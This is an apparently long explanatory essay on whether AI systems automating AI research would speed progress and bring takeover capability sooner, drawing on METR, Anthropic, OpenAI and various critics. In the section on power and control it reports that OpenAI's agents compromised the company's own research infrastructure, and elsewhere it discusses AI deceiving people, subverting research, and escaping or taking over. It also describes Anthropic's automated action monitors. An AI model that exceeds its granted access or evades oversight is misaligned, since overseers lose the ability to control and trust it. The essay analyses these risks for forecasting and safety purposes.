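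Language models might discover the new approach themselves. Byrnes doubts it, and expects them to remain helpful tools, like programming libraries or search engines. He also isn't sure it would matter if they did, because the dangerous period would still begin after the discovery. It would matter a good deal for the order of events, though, since automated research would have come first and brought takeover capability closer, perhaps by years. People could use the time before the discovery for safety work, but they wouldn't know when that time was about to end.

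The argument depends mostly on the premise that few hard problems remain once the new approach becomes useful. Byrnes defends this premise by arguing that smooth progress would require something to hold the approach back from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, while still letting it do impressive things. He can't think what that would be.

Recent AI history suggests that Byrnes should expect such obstacles even if he can't name them. A critic in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* argues that language models also have a simple core, explainable in about 30 pages, yet took many years of research. The same critic suggests that developers could combine brain-like learning with imitation or with language models, which would make the new systems useful earlier and the transition slower. Another objection in the comments is that Byrnes's most controversial claims rest mainly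 on his intuition.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) agrees that a new approach may be necessary but expects a much smoother change. As long as language models keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to replace them. If the models stall, companies will try the alternatives already available, and progress will probably resume from where it stopped at the same rate.

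The post also argues that the wait could be short. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *T* years has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. Language models in their modern form date from 2017, nine years before the post, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, it gives the same chance within a little over five years. Both figures are rough because each rests on a single interval.

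Part of this reply could support Byrnes's view. Astral Codex Ten says the most advanced companies could quickly give any new method the enormous computing power they already own. If the method needed only one gaming chip to match a person, those companies could run vast numbers of copies from the start. Progress would be smooth only if the new method started out inefficient, as language models did.

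Language models' progress since 2023 bears on just one of Byrnes's premises, that they can't reach superintelligence. He thinks they'll never, for example, write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. If they did, his argument would lose its starting point. But steady progress in language models can't show how quickly a different kind of AI would improve. To learn that it would improve slowly, people would have to see a new approach arrive, prove useful, and then take years of work and a great deal of computing power to reach superintelligence.

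The amount companies have spent on AI is slightly more informative. One critic of the essay argues that people who expected gradual progress predicted massive investment before superintelligence arrived, while people who expected a small team to leap ahead did not. The critic treats the investment as roughly two-to-one evidence for the gradual view. Someone who was 90% confident of a sudden leap should then drop only to about 82%.

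### Takeover capability before actual automation

The remaining argument assumes only that people are slow to hand over work AI could already do, and doesn't require a jump or a new kind of AI. AI might become able to automate research, then become able to take over, and only later do most of the research in practice.

One participant in an online discussion among AI safety researchers predicted that by the time AI systems had actually taken over most tasks that take a remote human expert a few days, they would already be able to do work that takes people months and to take over the world. The participant argued that automating a job takes time and tedious effort, and that it also requires releasing powerful systems widely, which companies wouldn't be willing to do.

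A delay in adoption matters more when AI is improving quickly. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a company needs a year to reorganise its work around each new ability, the company will always be using AI for much less than it can do. By the time it has handed over three-day tasks, its best systems can complete tasks eight times as long, or about five working weeks.

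Whether this reverses the order depends on the length of the delay. If AI systems became capable of takeover a year after they became capable of automating research, and the company needed 18 months to hand the research over to them, takeover capability would come six months before actual automation. With the same AI systems and a six-month delay, it would come six months after automation.

The argument also assumes that AI could escape or seize power from inside a company where people still did most of the work and had given it little authority. Christiano's account makes that doubtful, because he expects takeover to become possible largely through people handing over so much work and authority. A company that was slow to use AI would give it fewer opportunities. In the same discussion, the researcher who had raised the few-day tasks thought that even AI able to automate months of work might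 not easily take over if people used it very carefully.

That researcher also had a good answer about delay, at least for AI research. A company can automate its own laboratory without a public release or a professional licence, and it has more reason to automate this work than almost any other. Training runs also keep getting more expensive, while the effort of putting a finished system to use should stay roughly constant, so at some point getting more out of existing systems becomes the better investment. The original claim is more convincing for the economy as a whole. If AI research alone were automated quickly, people outside the companies might see little change before AI became extremely powerful.

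Events so far mostly support this view. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes engineers and researchers delegating larger and larger pieces of their work to AI. This doesn't show that AI does most of the research, but it suggests that the delay inside an AI company is fairly short.

The delay between AI becoming able to do work and people letting it do that work could still grow. Clark says that delegation requires confidence in a worker's skill and in its ability to work independently as people intend. An AI system's skill may keep rising after people's trust in it stops rising. A company that caught its best system deceiving people would have good reason to take work away from it, and this might happen as the system approached the ability to take over.

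This is the easiest of these arguments to test before it is too late. Companies could report how many tasks of each length their AI systems can complete reliably, and how many they actually do. If AI were doing most few-day research tasks while still failing careful tests of the skills a takeover would need, the predicted reversal would not have happened at those companies. If AI were getting better on those tests while people still did most of the work, the reversal would look much more likely.

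## The view that automating AI research would not speed progress much

A laboratory that quickly handed most of its work to AI might still not progress much faster. People who hold this view think that AI progress needs several things besides research labour, and that AI will change the world mainly by spreading through ordinary work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at the forecasting group Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, still expect explosive economic growth. Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to spread about as slowly as earlier technologies did.

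### Why more researchers may not be enough

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and he thinks these changes may have mattered as much. He expects smarter AI to be one part of a similarly broad change.

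Erdil thinks research is harder to automate than it looks. METR's tests give an AI system a compact task with a clear score, such as repairing a model after someone has scrambled some of its internal numbers. A person who could do that would probably be a good researcher, because people with such skills usually have many others, like following vague instructions in a very large codebase. But an AI system can be able to do the task without having those other skills.

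Events since then have weakened part of this argument. Erdil said he had never seen an AI model produce a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. OpenAI has since reported an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Patel, quoted at length in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, now argues that AI research resembles mathematics. Success in either field depends on persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas, he says, and in both, AI systems can practise on problems with checkable answers. Besiroglu could reply that a proof isn't a new concept. He had distinguished solving a neatly posed problem from finding ideas that make later discoveries possible, and AI research needs both.

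Erdil's argument about compute would apply even if AI could do all the research. More chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, and he thinks these experiments have driven much of the progress in AI software. Besiroglu pointed out that important ideas tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and that several of the biggest of these ideas, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were ways of using hardware better. AI software also began to improve faster at about the time developers began to scale up compute faster.

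Patel objected that this doesn't show that compute caused the progress, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make a third of their usual progress. Erdil answered that these researchers would benefit from what others discovered with plenty of compute, and that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has only a thirtieth. He compared research labour to the leadership of an army, which can be excellent and still not get far with 100 soldiers.

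Companies could measure some of this by giving their teams different amounts of compute and staff. Besiroglu said some already do, but he knew of no published results. He doubted the results would settle the question, because companies rarely try anything as lopsided as hugely increasing the number of researchers while adding hardly any chips.

METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is the most direct evidence against the sceptics so far. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the finding rests partly on the company's own index of benchmark scores, and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. In 2025, Erdil told Patel that he couldn't see much acceleration of research in the data.

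The study has weaknesses besides Anthropic's redactions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to list on the stock market. METR also ruled out only an acceleration in compute growth. It found that AI can speed up research while compute keeps growing, whereas Erdil asked how far research could go if labour multiplied and the stock of chips stayed almost fixed.

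### What OpenAI's research tasks show

The futurist Ramez Naam published a more quantitative version of the sceptical case in September 2026, before METR's study came out. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* relies partly on a chart from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The chart groups the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents by how long a person would need for them, and shows how often the agents succeeded with and without human help. By Naam's reading, agents working without help completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He puts their 80% time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, at roughly 15 minutes.

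METR had estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is 12 times as long. Naam extrapolates from another index to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (16 times as long) and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra (44 times). He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, though he concedes that the two sets of tasks differ.

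Time horizons clearly depend a great deal on the kind of task. Greenblatt's estimate for easily checked software tasks, by contrast, is far longer than METR's. Together, the two comparisons suggest that no single time horizon can show how close AI is to automating research, because research mixes both kinds of work.

Naam also says that July's results were similar to the average for January to July, which would mean little improvement. OpenAI says that success rates "generally increased" over the same months in several of the difficulty groups. Both statements could be true if the number of tasks grew quickly, because July's tasks would then make up much of the average. Suppose the success rate rose by three percentage points a month, from 70% in January to 88% in July, while the number of tasks doubled every month. About half of all the tasks would fall in July, and the average would be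 85%, close to July's rate.

OpenAI says its researchers' use of agents was growing rapidly, though it doesn't report a monthly doubling. Its statement about success may include tasks that people helped with, whereas Naam's horizon counts only unaided work. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. The chart is therefore weak evidence that progress was flat. OpenAI could show whether it was by publishing monthly rates of unaided success on tasks of constant difficulty.

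The chart is better evidence that agents still need supervision. OpenAI says people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That counts against full automation in the near future, but it doesn't show that AI is failing to speed up research. An agent that needs one correction during half a day's work can still save a researcher most of that time. METR found that much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as a research assistant.

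Naam claims more broadly that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of such a loop, a 10% improvement in AI would have to lead to at least another 10% through better research. If the loop were five to ten times too weak, the first 10% would lead to only another 1% or 2%, and later rounds would add even less, for a total improvement of about 11% to 12.5%.

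Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate that the feedback is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be getting stronger. Naam thinks diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research. Whether he is right depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly AI gets better at finding them. Researchers can measure this, but they have little good data so far.

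A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make a large difference. If a company doubled its pace and never sped up again, it would make ten years of progress in five. Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. He argues mainly against a runaway explosion, and even if he is right, automation could still bring AI capable of taking over years sooner.

In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam questions whether millions of AI researchers could make up for weak feedback. He argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with solving harder ones. If so, Cotra's jump from thousands of researchers to millions would speed up progress less than one would expect from the numbers. Many people credit a large group of agents with the Navier–Stokes proof, which suggests that parallel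 work can sometimes help with very hard problems. Naam accepts that the experimental data are thin, and that the harder question is whether agents working together can make conceptual breakthroughs.

### Learning from practice and wide use

AI systems also need data, and Erdil thinks companies will get much of it by deploying AI throughout the economy. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and the users' choices give OpenAI information that it couldn't easily produce in a laboratory. The whole economy built up the internet's store of text over about 30 years. A company that kept its AI inside a data centre would have no comparable source of data for the skills its systems still lacked.

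Reed (2026) builds on this in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, he says, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve this, because in most cases the relevant data don't exist. Reed also doubts that simulations would work, partly because automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they didn't yet understand.

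Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' response, in which automated researchers would first generate training material for fields where a computer can check the answers. They would then use the resulting AI to find a way of learning as efficiently as people do, so that learning each new field would take only a little real-world data. AlphaZero, which mastered chess within four hours, shows how well the first step can work. But the rules of chess provide a perfect simulation of the game, and no such rules exist for running a company or a military campaign.

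The optimists' plan depends on the second step, and nobody has yet found a learning method that efficient. If someone does, Reed's argument becomes much weaker. People often manage in new situations by trying things and collecting data as they go, and an AI system might do the same during a week at a new job. It would still have to wait for real events, but perhaps not for years. Researchers can test this by giving AI systems unfamiliar, messy work and measuring how fast they improve. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that some have started, and describes a real café and shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

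Reed's argument also matters less if a takeover needs only a few skills that AI can practise on a computer. Programming and hacking are much easier to simulate than politics, so AI could become dangerous while still being poor at most human work.

### Slow adoption, and power as distinct from intelligence

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI won't change the economy mainly through research. One of their reasons, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a summary and critique of their essay, is that research and development has contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. They also argue that most of a researcher's tasks depend on acting independently, handling images and other kinds of input, and keeping track of long projects. An AI system that could do all this could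 do most other jobs too, and automating those would be worth far more than automating research.

This argument is persuasive about economic value, but automating the work of a few thousand researchers, who produce a tiny share of the world's output, could determine when AI becomes capable of taking over. AI companies also train their systems heavily on programming and AI research, so these systems may learn to do that work long before they can do most other jobs.

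Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories gained little from electricity for decades because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. But slow adoption elsewhere doesn't have to slow AI research, since AI companies are among the first to use their own AI. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents did less than one workday for every human workday in its research organization, but by mid-August they were doing 3.1.

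The essay's other main argument is that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, by which Narayanan and Kapoor mean the ability to change one's environment. People have gained most of their power through tools and institutions, and they can use AI to gain more. They can also limit what an AI system may do, monitor it and shut it down, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work. They think companies will have commercial reasons to keep control, because poorly supervised AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

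In his account of takeover, Christiano agrees that AI would get its power largely from what people hand over, but he expects competition to make them hand over a great deal. AI's mistakes give companies a reason to check its work, and that protection would also weaken once AI became reliable, because companies could save money by checking less. AI systems can also gain access that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure. It shut down the affected service and restored it with tighter restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. Nobody can measure in advance whether such responses will keep working against more capable systems, but companies could report how much authority they give to AI and how often it exceeds that authority.

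### What the view implies for the two thresholds

If the sceptics are right, people will see AI transform ordinary work long before it can take over. In 2025 Erdil expected AI to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it perhaps 20% sooner. Besiroglu reasoned that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, each time with about a thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought AI might still need long-term coherence, independence and a full grasp of images and sound. At the same rate, these three would take nine years and a billionfold increase in compute, but he thought the world could afford only a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase.

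Patel objected that developers had taught models to reason with a small fraction of the compute they had already used, so the next abilities might also take little compute to add. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only because of everything researchers had built beforehand. Counting major abilities is too subjective to settle this, but Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI system could finish an unfamiliar, newly released video game, or if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion.

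On this view, research parity would not be a special turning point. AI would be changing many jobs at about the same time, and similar changes would continue in the following years. People could use those years to learn from accidents and change laws while AI was still spreading, even if AI systems contributed little to safety research.

But if Erdil and Barnett are right that an AI system can fully automate research only once it can do most other jobs, it will by then already have many of the abilities a takeover might need. The gap between being able to automate research and being able to take over would be narrower than in Cotra's sequence, where AI masters research before most other skills. Safety would depend more on how slowly people gave AI authority and control of machines.

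Slower progress wouldn't keep AI below the level needed for takeover indefinitely. Noahpinion points out that at the current steady pace, AI would become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years, even without an intelligence explosion. Besiroglu's position also depends on when AI reaches human level. When Patel asked him how likely an explosion from software alone would be if that happened in 2027, he answered "quite high". Reaching human level that soon, with so little extra compute, would mean software was already improving very quickly.

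## How much AI research AI systems do now

At some leading companies, AI systems write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people still decide what to study. No company has shown that its research would continue without its researchers, so present systems are probably still short of adequacy, the first of Cotra's stages, and well short of parity.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. Favaro and Clark report that Claude, Anthropic's model, can find its own method when an engineer gives it a goal, and can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified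 experiment. It is still much worse than people at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

### Who writes the code

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic counts only lines that reached production and that its records attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative, because the records have gaps and some of the lines not attributed to Claude came from other automatic tools. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

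Google's parent company says AI generates 50% of new code at Google (cited in Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Much of that code is for products that have little to do with AI research, so the figure doesn't show how much Google's AI researchers use AI. Google has also said that AI plays some part in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas (quoted in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

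The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores quality. According to a guess in a Redwood Research post, engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

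AI-written code may also cause trouble later. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, it is generally sloppier and less reliable than human engineers' code, and it is more common for nobody to understand how a piece of it works. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own. Low reliability matters less in AI research than in many other fields, because researchers usually run experiments in fairly small, self-contained projects.

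Tests of coding ability can miss these problems. SWE-bench, a standard test, gives a model a real bug report and checks whether its repair passes the software project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. But Whitfill et al. (cited in Chan, Winter et al.) found that project maintainers wouldn't merge many of the changes that pass.

Some of the extra code does useful work that people would never have made time for. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic didn't save four years of labour, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

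### From a share of the work to a speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 hours of that work instantly. The other ten hours take as long as before, so the project goes ten times as fast, and improving AI's part of the work can't speed it up further. In general, by Amdahl's law, if only a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI did the same 90 hours of work ten times as fast instead of instantly, the project would go only about 5.3 times as fast.

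Here *p* is a share of the time, which can be much smaller than the share of the code. In the invented example below, AI writes 80% of a project's lines, but these are the easier lines, which used to take only half of the coding time, and someone also has to check them.

| Part of the project | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 20 |
| Checking the AI's code | 0 | 5 |
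| Waiting for experiments to run | 30 | 30 |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The project goes about 18% faster. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and nobody had to check it, the project would still take 60 hours and go only 1.7 times as fast.

As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. Anthropic tried the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. This relieves some of the pressure on human reviewers, but people or later tests would still have to find the other two-thirds.

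Amdahl's law limits the speedup for a fixed set of tasks, but people can change which tasks they do. A researcher who used to wait for one experiment can supervise several projects at once, or choose research that needs a lot of coding and little judgement. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each person could direct far more work. The extra projects would also need compute, so Erdil's doubt about how much additional labour can achieve without more chips applies here too.

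In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much AI helped them. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports.

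According to Infobae, METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because people had answered quick Slack polls with little effort, and because one person working faster isn't the same as the whole company working faster. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own earlier research had also shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

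Even an accurate survey answer about productivity would leave the effect on AI progress uncertain. Anthropic estimated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one it observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If the October figure of 12 were right, progress would have more than doubled by Redwood's guess but less than doubled by Anthropic's estimate.

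### Doing research and choosing it

Anthropic gives every new model the same test of experimental work. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

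That is a large improvement, but Anthropic wouldn't necessarily be able to train its real models 52 times as fast. The result depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from important code. Claude also didn't have to choose what to improve or how to measure it. The test shows that AI is very good at the part of research where someone can score each attempt quickly.

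In a larger experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a team of Claude agents more freedom and asked them to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour.

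The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. This supports Christiano's expectation that AI will help with alignment before it can take over. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also had far more working time than the two people, who together would have worked about 80 hours in an ordinary week.

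Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement on a smaller scale, using records of real work. It found 129 moments when a researcher, while investigating something like a crashing training run, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the record up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

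In these cases, the researcher's choice was known to have room for improvement. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. If three-quarters of a researcher's choices were good, Mythos Preview would have the better idea in about 31% of cases overall. A researcher who could recognise those cases would gain a lot from asking it, but one who followed its suggestions every time would do worse than without it.

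Other evidence suggests AI's judgement is improving from a low level. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks. An automated system has generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Both tasks are easier than finding a question that changes the direction of a field. AI systems also still struggle with some engineering. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

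Anthropic doubts that this weakness will hold AI back for long. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. But once experiments take little human time, a laboratory can think of far more than it has the compute for, so somebody has to choose which to run. Anthropic says it already has many more ideas and projects than it can pursue. Good judgement may therefore become more valuable, at least until AI has it too.

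### What it means for AI to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

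In August, Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds was at AL3, where people directed Claude closely. None was at AL5, where AI would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use by itself.

Claude's contribution may have grown more gradually than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests, because that figure counts only tasks in which Claude did most of the work. If AI went from doing 45% of every task to doing 55%, the share of tasks in which it did most of the work would jump from zero to 100%. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. Their ratings may overstate AI's contribution, and the records may omit decisions people made in conversation. Independent people could check the ratings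 by rating a sample of the same tasks.

People supervising AI at AL4 can't follow everything it does, and AI now does most of the monitoring. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to over 21,000 blocked actions out of more than a billion decisions that month. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. Researchers also see the results of the work they assign.

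OpenAI described its own systems more cautiously in September, when it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting priorities. Such a system can save a great deal of time, but its work would soon stop without people to assign tasks and correct mistakes.

### What time horizons can no longer measure

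METR's time horizon, the best-known outside measure of what AI can do alone, is the time a person needs for software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before.

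A 50% success rate is too low for work that nobody checks. An agent with an even chance of completing each step of a five-step project completes the whole project only about 3% of the time. At an 80% success rate per step, it succeeds about a third of the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, even though its horizon at 50% was longer than theirs. The model had improved mainly on longer tasks, which it still often failed.

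The measure has also become unreliable for the most capable models. To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. When a model passes nearly every task, a few failures can move the estimate by many hours. The upper end of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from too little data. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it can measure without new tasks.

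Longer tasks would fix benchmarks' limited range, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that benchmarks also leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as unclear aims and coordination between projects. Most test software engineering and very little of choosing ideas. This may be why, in Naam's comparison, agents' time horizons were so much shorter on OpenAI's real research tasks than on METR's tasks. High scores show that AI is getting closer to automating research, but not how much is left to automate.

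### How much faster Anthropic is going

The estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that the models' scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval leaves out some sources of uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

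METR's estimate is higher than an earlier one of 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in speed. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to trust METR on this. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

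Anthropic's own estimate was lower. In August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below two times. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures.

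The two organisations may disagree less than these numbers suggest, because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's speed before October 2025. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic now works at twice its earlier speed and would work at 1.2 times its earlier speed without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The real figure would be a little higher, because Anthropic was already using some AI in the earlier period.

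A company can therefore speed up a great deal while its AI systems still depend on people. In May, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its February risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had found AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

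### Measuring the distance to adequacy and parity

Anthropic's research would be at parity only if losing its people slowed it less than losing its AI, which would reduce its speed by 40%. The evidence suggests that losing the people would slow it more, since they direct or supervise everything in the index and still make the most important choices. Adequacy is harder to judge. The absence of AL5 work shows that Anthropic doesn't leave its agents to do research alone, but they might be able to do a little if it did.

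Toner and colleagues conclude that existing evidence is too weak to measure how far automation has gone, and that almost all of it depends on what companies choose to release. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures to improve on this. In one, which is close to Cotra's thought experiment, researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems alone, people alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone beat people alone, it would have reached parity on those tasks. If it also beat the mixed teams, adding people would only make the results worse, as it does in chess.

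Such experiments are expensive, and the results depend on how skilled the people are and which tasks the organisers choose. A test lasting a few days would also miss the errors that Cotra expects to build up slowly and bring an agent-run laboratory to a halt. Several of the other measures would use records of a company's ordinary work.

| What to measure | Possible sign of more automation | How it could mislead |
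|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, and more time directing AI and checking its work | A change in company priorities can have the same effect |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people for the same amount of research | Companies may hire more people while AI makes each of them more productive |
| Compute's share of research spending | Money moves from salaries to compute | Larger training runs also raise the share |
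| Actions AI may take without approval | AI can start important work by itself | Permission shows trust, which may be misplaced |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | The amount falls faster each year | Some of the gain may come from training larger models |

No single row would be enough. If researchers spent less time coding and the compute needed for a given score also fell unusually fast, automation would be a more likely explanation than if only one of these changes occurred. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want companies to record how often AI's work contains errors that human reviewers miss, how often AI tries to subvert the research, and how much it influences major decisions such as whether to start a large training run. Some of this is commercially sensitive, so they suggest companies could report it confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

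The same measures could show whether AI helps safety research as much as capabilities research, if companies compared the gains of their safety teams with those of the teams that train new models. Anthropic has released one related figure, on how it divides its compute. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for all AI research, and about 12% of the compute it used for research that AI was driving.

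## Whether automated research would feed on itself

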